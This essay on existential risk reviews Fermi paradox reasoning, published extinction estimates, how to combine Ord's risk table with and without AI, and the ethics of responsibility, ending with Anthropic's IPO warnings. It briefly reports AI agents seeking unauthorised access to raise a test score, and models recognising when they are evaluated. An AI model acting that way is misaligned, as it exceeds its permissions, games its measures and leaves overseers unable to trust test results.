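R is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the fraction with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets in each such system. The next three factors are the fraction of habitable planets where life arises, the fraction of living planets where intelligence develops, and the fraction of intelligent civilisations that become detectable. L is the number of years they stay detectable. Researchers usually enter a single best guess for each factor, and many get a large N.

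Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that using single estimates for uncertain factors creates the paradox. In their simplified example, the chance of a civilisation at each star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If every factor is set to the midpoint, 0.1, that chance is one in a billion. With 100 billion stars, we should expect 100 civilisations, and the chance of an empty galaxy is e^(−100), or practically zero. But when they draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because several factors can be low at once.

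An average can therefore be high even when an empty galaxy is quite likely. If N has a 50% chance of being 200 and a 50% chance of being zero, its average is 100, but we should not be surprised to find nobody.

Sandberg and colleagues replaced the best guesses in the Drake equation with ranges. The widest range by far is for how easily life begins, which they think is uncertain by at least 200 powers of ten. The average value of N, the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, is 27 million, yet there is a 52% chance that N is below one, which they treat as the chance that we are alone in the galaxy. They then worked out how different kinds of failure to detect aliens change the estimates.

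| What astronomers have not found | Chance that we are alone in the galaxy | Median share of habitable planets where life arises | Median L in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before counting any silence | 52% | 64% | 1 million |
| A civilisation at any of 1,000 stars | 53% | 9% | 860,000 |
| A civilisation within 59 light years | 57% | 3 in a million | 450,000 |
| A civilisation using most of a galaxy's starlight | 66% | 4 in 10¹⁹ | 900,000 |
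| Any settlement of our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 3 in 10³⁸ | 1 million |

The absence of visible aliens sharply lowers the estimate of how often life arises, but it lowers the estimated median lifetime of civilisations by about half at most. Because it mainly changes our estimate of how often life arises, the factor we know least about, Sandberg and colleagues conclude that it is only very weak evidence that we will soon die out.

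"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" concludes that the filter is probably behind us, but this depends on how much each factor is allowed to vary. The model lets the fraction of civilisations that become detectable range only from 1% to 100%, so it cannot represent a filter that stops all but one in a million at that step. The paper acknowledges that its conclusion could change if this fraction were radically uncertain, or if the steps behind us were uncertain by less than seven powers of ten. It makes a strong case against confidently expecting other civilisations to exist. Its case that the filter is behind us is weaker, though still better supported than the view that the filter is ahead, because biologists do not know how life began.

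### Civilisations that come and go

Blanco and colleagues suggest another explanation, that civilisations are common but active only part of the time. They multiply a civilisation's total lifespan by its duty cycle, the fraction of that time it is active, to estimate how long others could detect it. Their lowest duty cycle is 0.38, so if there were a million civilisations, 380,000 would still be active at any moment. For intermittency alone to explain the silence, the duty cycle would have to be around one in a million.

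Some traces would also remain during the inactive periods. Carbon tetrafluoride, an industrial gas, can stay in an atmosphere for 1,000 years or more. Intermittent activity explains missing radio signals better than it explains the absence of settlements, since a colony could survive a collapse on its home planet.

Astronomers may also not have looked far enough. *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Fermi Paradox* (2016) attributes the absence of visible aliens to how little of the galaxy anyone has reached. That could explain the missing signals, but if interstellar travel is practical, it doesn't explain why no older civilisation has spread to our neighbourhood.

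### What the silence says about us

The answer depends on how likely we thought it was, before looking at the sky, that the steps leading to our stage are extremely hard. In a simple calculation, we assume a 10% chance that almost every civilisation at our stage fails to become visible. We also assume that we would see no aliens if either the earlier steps are extremely hard or this later filter exists, and that we would see some otherwise.

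| Chance, before looking, that the earlier steps are extremely hard | Chance of a filter ahead, after finding silence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 11% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 1% | 92% |

The 50% row best matches the uncertainty that Sandberg and colleagues describe, and there the silence nearly doubles the original 10%. It should frighten only someone who is almost certain that life and intelligence arise easily. The figures leave out the dispute over whether our own existence is evidence that they do, and anyone who thinks it is would get a higher figure. A civilisation that never becomes visible has also not necessarily died out, because it could last for millions of years without leaving its planet.

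In 1978, the astronomer Carl Sagan called it "quite premature" to conclude from the silence that civilisations are either extremely rare or doomed (quoted in Nielsen 2023). Evidence that life had begun independently on Mars could change that, because the origin of life would then probably not be the hard step. A later step, such as the evolution of complex cells, might still be the hard one. But if the discovery cut the chance in the middle row from 50% to 5%, the chance of a filter ahead would rise from 18% to 69%.

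## Combining the estimates, with and without AI

Researchers estimate the overall probability of catastrophe either by asking people for a single number or by estimating each hazard separately and combining the results. Both methods rely mostly on judgement, because no worldwide civilisation has ended before. The best-known overall estimates range from 1% to 19%, but they do not all refer to the same outcome.

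| Estimate | Horizon | Outcome | Overall chance | Chance from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford survey, July 2008 | By 2100 | Extinction | 19% | 5% |
| Ord, 2020 | Next 100 years | Existential catastrophe | 1 in 6 | 1 in 10 |
| Tournament, 2022: superforecasters | By 2100 | Extinction | 1% | 0.4% |
| Tournament, 2022: experts | By 2100 | Extinction | 6% | 3% |
| Lancet Commission, October 2026 | By 2100 | Extinction | "Non-zero" | Uses the tournament's figures |

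Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom ran the 2008 survey at a conference on global catastrophic risks. They advised readers to treat the results with caution. Attendees were probably more worried than average, and the analysis left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

Ord's figure is one philosopher's judgement, and it covers more than extinction. The Lancet Commission adds no independent estimate for AI. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, traces its AI figures to the 2022 tournament, so anyone who cites both and treats their agreement as further evidence counts the same answers twice.

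Different time horizons explain little of the gap. A 6% risk over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 is equivalent to about 7.6% over a full century if the annual risk is constant.

### The forecasting tournament

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Ezra Karger and colleagues, 2023) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. The participants included 89 superforecasters, who had good records of forecasting events months or a few years ahead, and 80 experts, who worked on AI, biology, nuclear weapons, climate or existential risk in general.

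Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, joined mixed teams of superforecasters and experts, and finally read another team's arguments. Because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, the organisers rewarded near-term accuracy, persuasive explanations and correct guesses about other participants' answers. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000.

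| Cause, by 2100 | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.4% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Engineered disease | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure gives the chance that a catastrophe would kill everyone, but only roughly, because medians from separate questions do not divide exactly. For AI, this chance is about 20% for superforecasters and 25% for experts, so they disagree mainly about whether a catastrophe will happen. For engineered disease, it is about 1% for superforecasters and 33% for experts, so most of their disagreement is about whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction. The epidemic equation supports the superforecasters' lower figure for disease, because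 some people escape infection even in a very contagious outbreak.

Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap on AI. The most and least worried participants made similar forecasts for the next few years, so hardly any event in that time could prove either side wrong. Their starting assumptions also differed. Many superforecasters gave weight to how rarely anything kills a tenth of humanity, while many experts thought a new kind of technology made that record a poor guide.

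Such a gap can remain even after both groups see the same evidence. Suppose the evidence is ten times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. This multiplies each group's odds by ten, so the superforecasters' estimate rises from 0.4% to 3.9% and the experts' from 3% to 24%. The difference between them grows from about 3 percentage points to about 20.

The institute tried again in 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. After eight weeks, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.1% to 0.12%. For the next 1,000 years, using a broader definition of a bad outcome, the worried group put the chance at 40% and the sceptics at 30%, which suggests that a large part of their disagreement was about timing.

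An assessor who wants to combine two groups' estimates into one number has to choose how to average them. The ordinary average of 0.4% and 3% is 1.7%, which suits someone who thinks each group is equally likely to be right. The geometric average, the square root of their product, is 1.1%. A report should also give both original figures, because neither average shows that they differ by a factor of 7.5.

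### How the short-range forecasts turned out

In 2025 the institute compared the tournament's short-range forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

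Forecasters in a later survey by the institute made a similar error, TIME reports. Between December 2024 and February 2025, 46 biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters estimated when AI would outperform people on a difficult test of problem-solving in virus research. Most expected this to happen after 2030. In April 2025, researchers announced that leading AI systems had already done it.

These results favour the experts on the speed of AI progress. The mathematics medal alone favours them by 8.6 to 2.3, or almost four to one. The results are weaker evidence about extinction, because someone can be wrong about when AI becomes capable and still be right that killing everyone is hard. The 2025 check also found no relation between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of AI risk. But anyone who quotes the 0.4% should add that the people who gave that estimate expected much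 slower progress.

In surveys, AI researchers give higher figures for a wider outcome. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, was 5%. The median rose to 10% when the question specified that this would happen because people could not control AI. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the wording must have affected the answers. Depending on the version of the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%.

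Some experts may disagree because they have not heard the same arguments. In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that power is useful for almost any goal. The experts who knew least about such ideas tended to be the least worried.

### Building a total from Ord's table

Ord gives separate chances of an existential catastrophe over the next 100 years in *The Precipice*.

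| Cause | Chance |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI (systems whose goals conflict with people's) | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
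| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |

Ord has explained the AI figure as a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, multiplied by a 20% chance that they then lose control of their future.

If the causes are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is the product of the chances of escaping each one. The total risk is therefore

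1 − 0.9 × (29/30)² × 0.98 × 0.999³ × 0.9999² = 17.8%

The asteroid and stellar entries are too small to affect the result. Simply adding the entries gives 19%, which is slightly too high.

Ord's own total of 1 in 6, or 16.7%, is slightly lower than 17.8%. He did not intend his rounded figures to add up exactly, and the causes are probably not independent. Hostility between great powers, for example, could make nuclear war, biological weapons and careless AI development all more likely. The dangers would then tend to occur in the same possible futures, which lowers the chance that at least one occurs. Given these entries, the total must lie between 10%, the largest, and 19%, their sum, however the causes are linked.

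Errors in the individual estimates affect the total much more than how the risks are linked. Ord warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If all were three times too high, the total would be about 6%, and if all were three times too low, it would be 47%. Better estimates of natural hazards would barely change the total. Even if their combined risk were as high as 1 in 870, the looser per-century limit from the survival record, the total would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points.

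### Taking AI out of the total

Leaving the AI entry out of the calculation gives

1 − (29/30)² × 0.98 × 0.999³ × 0.9999² = 8.7%

On these figures, AI accounts for about half the risk. Removing it lowers the total by 9.1 percentage points rather than 10, because in some possible futures another catastrophe would have happened anyway.

Subtracting the entry for unaligned AI leaves the other entries unchanged, although Ord estimated them for a world that is developing AI. For example, TIME reported that the average respondent to the 2025 survey put the annual risk of a human-caused pandemic at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI could match a team of experts on the virus test. Over a century, the chance of at least one such pandemic would be 26% at the lower rate and 78% at the higher. Most of these pandemics would not threaten civilisation, and the size of the increase was estimated by people who had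 misjudged AI's progress. Still, a world without AI would not face this added risk, and the subtraction does not remove it.

AI could also reduce other dangers, and a civilisation without AI would lack that protection. AI might speed up vaccine design, find faults in software before attackers do, or detect a new disease in wastewater data.

In the table below, AI changes the entries for engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers, both of which Ord puts at 1 in 30. The changes are illustrative.

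| What AI does to both entries | Their size without AI | Total risk without AI | Reduction from 17.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles them | 1 in 60 | 5.5% | 12.3 points |
| Nothing | 1 in 30 | 8.7% | 9.1 points |
| Halves them | 1 in 15 | 14.9% | 2.9 points |

If AI reduced these dangers to much less than half their size, a world without AI could even be riskier than one with it. An assessor should therefore specify whether "without AI" means a world that never develops advanced AI or one that develops it and keeps it under control, since the second could keep the better defences. Ord's table fits neither exactly, because it does not give the other risks separately for each world.

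### Mistakes in comparing and combining

Overlapping categories are easy to miss. The 2008 survey gave a 4% chance of extinction from all wars and 1% from nuclear wars, so adding them counts nuclear war twice. The Lancet Commission's categories also overlap. As quoted by Common Dreams, the Commission includes autonomous nuclear weapons among the malicious uses of AI, and the use of nuclear weapons by AI among the routes to nuclear war. An assessor should assign each scenario to one category, for example by its first cause, before adding the estimates.

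Newspapers often put estimates for different outcomes side by side. Anderson quotes Dario Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI and Elon Musk's 20% chance of "annihilation". Amodei's higher number does not show that he thinks extinction is more likely than Musk does, because things could go very badly without humanity dying out.

Assuming that a short-term risk will stay constant can also mislead. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. A 10% risk in every decade would come to 65% over a century. But someone who expects the danger to peak when AI first overtakes people would expect a much lower risk in later decades if humanity survives this one.

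The result of a survey can depend on which experts are chosen. Suppose 100 of a field's 1,000 researchers put the risk at 20% and the other 900 put it at 1%. The average across the field is 2.9%, but a survey at a conference on the danger that attracted 50 people from each group would find an average of 10.5%. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, whose movement treats existential risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some people join a field because they find its arguments convincing, so their concern isn't necessarily a bias. The remedy is to define the group by its knowledge, invite people at random, and report how many replied.

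### Thorstad's criticism of high estimates

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in his essay series *Exaggerating the Risks* that many published estimates are much higher than the evidence supports. He says Ord gives too little argument for his estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered disease, given that killing nearly everyone would be extremely difficult. On AI, he objects that Carlsmith moves too easily from claiming that power would be useful to a system to claiming that the system would try to disempower humanity.

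Defenders of high estimates can reply that weaknesses in their arguments do not show that the risk is low. Calculations from past disasters leave out technologies with no track record, and any extremely small estimate is hard to defend because the argument behind it may be flawed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also sought unauthorised access to get a better test score, which partly supports the step Thorstad questions.

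Thorstad has the stronger case on disease because of the epidemic equation. His criticism is also a reason to doubt confident high estimates of the risk from AI, but the forecasters' record since 2022 makes confident low estimates doubtful too.

In *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad points out that a high, constant risk implies a short expected future for humanity, which supporters of high estimates often overlook. If the risk per century stays at r, humanity can expect to survive (1 − r)/r more centuries, which is only five when r is 1 in 6. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that to six, because every later century would be as dangerous as before. People who believe both that the present risk is high and that humanity probably has a vast future therefore need a reason to expect the risk to fall.

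Ord argues that the present danger comes from having great destructive power without enough wisdom, and that this can last a few centuries at most before humanity either learns restraint or destroys itself. If the risk fell to 1 in 10,000 per century after this one, removing this century's risk would add about 1,700 expected centuries. His argument shows why a high risk can't last indefinitely, but it is weaker evidence that the risk will fall that far, because a civilisation could also survive for a long time at moderate risk.

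### The Lancet Commission and lost years of health

The Lancet Commission measured threats in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each of which is a year of healthy life lost to early death, illness or disability. According to Infobae's *La humanidad todavía tiene capacidad de actuar* (2026), the 35 commissioners reviewed hundreds of threats and chose 17. Each would cause more than a billion DALYs by 2100 in their reference scenario or, in the case of nuclear war and malicious AI use, could cause extinction. For comparison, COVID-19 caused about 500 million DALYs.

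The commissioners then estimated how much of each loss could be prevented by policy. The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* defines the preventable part as the difference between a plausible best and a plausible worst scenario for 2025 to 2100.

| Threat | Healthy years at stake by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 billion |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 billion |
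| Income inequality | 13.8 billion |
| Malicious use of AI | 10.4 billion |
| Climate change | 1.9 billion |

The climate figure compares warming of about 1.8 °C with warming of 4.4 °C. It counts effects such as extreme heat and air pollution but does not fully count drought, failed harvests or displacement. The Commission warns that its figures are not a ranking and that the threats overlap.

These totals measure something different from an extinction estimate. Obesity harms a huge number of people in almost every plausible future, while the AI figure averages futures with little harm and a few terrible ones. DALYs also count only losses to people who have lived, so they leave out everyone who would never be born after an extinction.

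The Commission judged that only two of the 17 threats, nuclear war (through worldwide famine) and malicious use of AI, could cause extinction this century. "Malicious use" covers the design of biological weapons, attacks on health care and finance, and even loss of control, which can happen without anyone intending harm. Natural pandemics have their own entry but engineered ones do not, so removing AI from the list would also remove much of the danger from biological weapons.

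The list leaves out some hazards that could be just as deadly. Anderson reports that the Commission thought asteroids and supervolcanoes could in theory cause extinction but were too unlikely to matter before 2100. The Commission also left out mirror life because it was too early to include it, according to CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a podcast with the Commission's co-chair.

The Commission acknowledges that its evidence on AI is weak. In its report, quoted by CNN, it found "wide divergence" among forecasters and noted that no malicious AI event of truly global magnitude has happened. Its AI figure is therefore theoretical, while its figures for obesity and smoking rest on decades of health records. The forecasting tournament behind its extinction odds also ended a month before ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

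In a rough calculation, separate from the Commission's own, the expected loss depends heavily on the choice of forecasters. If eight billion people died with an average of 40 healthy years ahead of them, the loss would be 320 billion healthy years. Multiplying that by the superforecasters' 0.4% gives an expected loss of 1.3 billion, barely above the threshold for the list, while using the experts' 3% gives 9.6 billion.

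## How foresight changes responsibility

An estimate of a danger does not determine who is responsible for addressing it. One common argument derives responsibility from knowledge in four steps.

1. Nobody deserves blame for a disaster they could neither foresee nor prevent.
2. Science lets a civilisation foresee some disasters, which removes the excuse of ignorance.
3. Technology lets it prevent some of them, which removes the excuse of inability.
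4. A civilisation that can foresee and prevent a disaster is therefore responsible if it lets the disaster happen.

### Testing the four steps

The opening step is true but too weak, because either ignorance or the inability to prevent a harm is enough to excuse someone. Astronomers know that nearby supernovae are dangerous, but nobody is to blame for failing to stop one. People who can foresee a disaster but can't prevent it have at most a duty to prepare for it.

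Foresight also comes in degrees. In early 2025 astronomers estimated that asteroid 2024 YR4 had a 3.1% chance of hitting Earth. That was high enough to require more observations but not to require moving a city. The second step therefore needs a threshold for how likely a danger must be before people are obliged to respond, and that threshold depends on how burdensome the response would be.

The word "can" in the third step raises a harder problem, because governments, companies and individuals make the decisions, not the civilisation as a whole, and each controls only part of the outcome. The nuclear powers are physically able to dismantle their warheads, for example, but no president can dismantle another country's.

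Derek Parfit argues in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people can be to blame for a harm even when each contributes very little to it. He imagines 1,000 torturers who each press a button that increases the pain of 1,000 victims by an amount too small to notice, but who together cause agony. Parfit concludes that each torturer acts wrongly because they know that they are part of a group whose combined actions cause great harm. By the same reasoning, a country that produces 1% of the world's emissions cannot excuse itself on the grounds that its own share would hardly change the temperature.

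After an extinction, nobody would be left to assign blame, so the useful kind of responsibility is a duty to act beforehand.

### Jonas and the duty to find out

The philosopher Hans Jonas argues in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that older ethics dealt mainly with neighbours and contemporaries, because people's actions seldom affected anyone else. Technology now affects the whole planet and people not yet born, but the ability to predict its effects has lagged behind. He concludes that people with such power have a duty to find out what its effects will be, and that they should give more weight to the bad forecasts when forecasts conflict.

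Jonas defends this bias by comparing what people stand to lose. Evolution takes small steps and can survive its mistakes, but modern technology takes a few enormous steps. He argues that people may gamble with their own money, and sometimes with their own lives, but not with the existence of humanity, which does not belong to them. He accepts that a statesman may risk his nation's survival to save it from destruction, but not to give it a more splendid future.

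Jonas's rule is hard to apply when every option comes with a bad forecast. Suppose research on a virus has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a pandemic but lowers the chance of a natural one by 3 in 10,000. Someone who considers only the forecast about the laboratory will forbid research that lowers the overall risk of a pandemic. The rule works only if people also consider bad forecasts about inaction, and then they have to compare probabilities after all.

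### Culpable ignorance and the negligence test

Ignorance does not excuse people who should have known better. Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) describes a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He did not know the danger, but his mistake began earlier, when he failed to read a medical journal that explained it.

Michael Zimmerman argues that people are to blame for their ignorance only if it results from something they knew was wrong at the time. On this view, a doctor who didn't read medical journals because he sincerely believed they were a waste of time isn't to blame for what he didn't know. The argument has some force against blaming individuals, whose past thoughts are hard to establish. It is weaker against blaming governments and companies, because they often leave written evidence of what they knew and which checks they skipped.

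An AI developer may also know that its tests miss things. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned in the documents for its share sale that some capabilities may remain undiscovered until after release. The company also wrote that models may recognise when it is evaluating them, which limits what its tests can establish, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. A developer that knows its tests have these limits can't later plead complete ignorance of a danger they missed, even if it didn't know what the danger was.

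How much effort people owe depends on the stakes. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand considered the case of a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. He reasoned that an owner is negligent if a precaution costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, and L is the loss. If the precaution reduces the risk without eliminating it, P should be the size of the reduction, though people often use the whole risk by mistake.

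The chance that an undiscovered asteroid over 1 km across will hit Earth this century is roughly 1 in 120,000. If an impact would kill 820 million people, the expected loss is about 6,800 lives, or $6.8 billion at $1 million per life. A survey that halved the risk would be worth $3.4 billion, so governments would have a duty to fund it if it cost less than that. Counting the whole risk instead could lead them to approve a survey that cost twice as much as it was worth.

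### Natural, inherited and created dangers

The formula treats all dangers alike, whatever their origin, but most people think it matters whether they are creating a danger or failing to stop one.

| Relation to the danger | Example | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | An asteroid | Anyone able to help, in proportion to their means |
| Inherited | Nuclear arsenals; carbon dioxide already in the air | Those who now control the danger or still profit from it |
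| Newly created | Mirror bacteria; advanced AI | Those who would create it |

Philippa Foot used two cases to distinguish a duty to rescue from a duty not to harm. In one, a driver hurrying to save five people from drowning passes someone else who needs help. In the other, she can reach the five only by running over a person trapped on the road. If she drives on, five people survive and one dies in both cases, but nearly everyone thinks she may do so only in the first.

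Duties to rescue can still be strong. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that walking past a drowning child to keep one's clothes clean is seriously wrong. A government that refused to pay for a cheap asteroid survey would be acting in much the same way.

The duty not to impose a risk is usually stronger than the duty to remove a natural one, since a person can almost always meet it by doing nothing, and the people endangered have not agreed to the risk. However, giving imposed risks extra weight can lead to the wrong answer when the same people bear the risk and receive the benefit. Suppose a technology would remove a natural extinction risk of 5 in a million and add a new one of 1 in a million. If imposed risks count ten times as much as natural ones, the new risk counts as 10 in a million, and the technology is ruled out even though it would make everyone safer. The extra weight makes sense when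 some people would gain by endangering others, but here it protects nobody. This comparison is harder to rely on in practice because the estimate of the benefit often comes from whoever wants to build the technology.

Leaders can become responsible for a danger they inherited if they choose to prolong it. Today's leaders did not invent nuclear weapons, but warheads need maintenance, and a government that orders missiles to last until 2075 is choosing to continue the risk. Carbon dioxide already emitted is different because it remains in the air whatever people now decide. The case for making rich countries pay more for climate change rests partly on the wealth they inherited from the factories that released the gas.

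### Whose loss counts

Parfit also asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between losing 99% and losing everyone was far greater, because Earth could remain habitable for another billion years and extinction would prevent all the lives that might follow.

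Longtermists value a reduction in extinction risk by multiplying it by the number of future lives at stake. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10¹⁶ future people if humanity never leaves Earth. On that estimate, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would save ten billion expected lives, more than the number of people now alive.

Derek Parfit identified a problem for the view that duties to future generations rest on avoiding harm. Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations different people exist. Someone born into a depleted world cannot complain that an earlier policy made her worse off, since without it she would never have been born. Longtermists avoid the problem by comparing outcomes, even when no particular person is made worse off. People who think an act can be wrong only if it is bad for somebody will reject this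 approach.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) bases its case on the benefits to people who already exist. With 8.2 billion people alive, cutting the risk of everyone's death by one in a million saves about 8,200 expected lives, around 340 of them in the United States. If the US government values a life at $10 million, roughly the figure its agencies use for road safety and pollution rules, it should pay up to $3.4 billion for that reduction, even if it ignores foreigners and future generations.

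| Whose loss counts | Value of cutting extinction risk by one in a million | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 8,200 expected lives | Losing everyone is only about 1% worse than losing 99% |
| Future generations | 10 billion expected lives | Can justify almost any sacrifice today |
| Humanity as such (Jonas) | Jonas gives no number | Does not say how much to spend |

The argument for protecting the lives of people alive today is the most secure basis for public policy because it needs the fewest disputed premises. Even the superforecasters' 0.4% chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 would mean about 33 million expected deaths in a population of today's size. But this argument doesn't cover permanent disempowerment, which could happen without anyone dying. Judging that outcome requires a view about what makes the future worth having, which reopens the dispute over how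 to define existential risk.

### Objections to acting on foresight

Forecasts of disaster have often been wrong, as the famine predictions of the 1960s were. A poor record is a reason to assign new warnings a lower probability, but the negligence test can still require a precaution when most warnings are false. If one warning in ten is correct, a measure that would prevent the whole loss is worth up to a tenth of that loss. Jonas adds that people make gloomy forecasts to prevent them from coming true, so a forecaster may deserve credit for being wrong. Any failed forecaster could use that defence, so it is not enough by itself. Forecasters should state in advance what they expect to happen if nobody acts and if somebody does.

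Large stakes can also seem to justify coercion. Jonas, for example, wondered whether a well-meaning autocracy might impose the necessary sacrifices more effectively than a democracy. Under the longtermist calculation, a policy that killed a million people but lowered extinction risk by one in a billion would save ten million expected lives. If only present people count, it would save about eight lives. Cremer and Kemp use the term "response risk" for the danger that measures against catastrophe will themselves do harm, and they say history offers many precedents.

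Defenders can reply that a proper calculation counts the harm done by the response, including the chance that emergency powers become permanent. That helps, but people's rights would still depend on somebody's estimate. Shulman and Thornley offer a better answer. They propose that governments spend on prevention only what ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports, because citizens could accept that policy without believing in longtermism.

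Even ordinary cost-benefit analysis can neglect present suffering. Charity evaluators estimate that some health programmes in poor countries save a life for about $5,000, so $1 billion could save 200,000 people. To save as many expected lives among people now alive, $1 billion spent on preventing extinction would have to lower the risk by about 1 in 41,000. A reduction of one in a million would save far fewer, yet it would easily justify the spending under the American government's figure of $10 million per life. Some measures, such as early detection of new diseases, also help people now. Money spent on other measures is unavailable for such help, so an assessor should compare the proposal with the best alternative use of the money.

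Blaming "humanity" raises a different problem, because it seems to make a subsistence farmer share responsibility for AI and nuclear weapons. The word can accurately describe the people at risk, but it is nearly always too broad for those who cause the risk. Cremer and Kemp note that research on existential risk is concentrated in a few elite universities and depends heavily on very rich donors, and they argue that its ideas suit the interests of elites who are adding to the danger. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September (according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), or one for every 1.5 million people alive. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he is "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and people are making decisions about AI (quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*).

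### If we don't build it, others will

Anthropic is an unusually well-documented example of a developer that foresees a possible catastrophe and builds anyway. According to Antena 3's *Anthropic se listează pe bursă*, a Romanian summary of CNN's coverage, the company's share sale documents promise an "era of miracles" and warn that the technology could lead to human extinction.

Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) quotes the warning in full, and the wording is more guarded than the headline. Anthropic reports that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without adequate safeguards. It gives no probability and does not say whether it shares the concern. The warning is excellent evidence that Anthropic foresaw the risk but poor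 evidence of its size, because companies list even remote dangers to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Amodei has gone further in public, putting the chance that things go very badly at 25%. That figure also covers severe misuse and the destabilisation of society, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, but the negligence test can require action at a much smaller chance of extinction. If each life is valued at $1 million, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth $8.2 billion, about half of the $16.3 billion in revenue that Anthropic reported for the first six months of 2026.

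Anthropic also warned in the filing that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Slower improvement could reduce its revenue, more than 80% of which came from models less than six months old in the latest quarter. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic will not slow down alone and believes it will lose to its rivals unless its AI can help build better AI.

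Developers of a dangerous technology may argue that someone else would build it anyway. This can mean that refusing would make no difference, or that refusing would make things worse. The first defence fails because a hired killer is still a murderer even if the client had a second killer waiting. Every developer could make the same excuse, and then nobody would be responsible for a danger that all of them had created.

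The argument that someone else would do the work anyway is stronger when that person would do more harm. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a chemist, George, who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the work more zealously. Williams used the case to argue that George's own convictions matter as well as the consequences. But if George is right about his rival, taking the job would at least reduce the danger.

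A careful AI developer usually adds a company to the race instead of replacing one, so its entry does not automatically reduce the overall risk. Suppose four developers each have a 2% annual chance of causing a disaster, and a fifth, with a 0.5% chance, is deciding whether to join them. If it joins and the other four carry on as before, the total risk rises.

| What the fifth developer does | Risk from each of the other four | Total annual risk |
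|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 2% | 7.8% |
| Joins, without influencing the others | 2% | 8.2% |
| Joins, and its methods spread | 1.5% | 6.3% |
| Joins, and the race speeds up | 2.5% | 10.1% |

For this defence to hold, the developer must therefore be safer than its rivals and also make them safer, by enough to outweigh the risk it adds by speeding them up. An outsider can check whether competitors have copied its safety methods but can't observe how fast they would have moved without it, so the central claim in the defence is very hard to verify.

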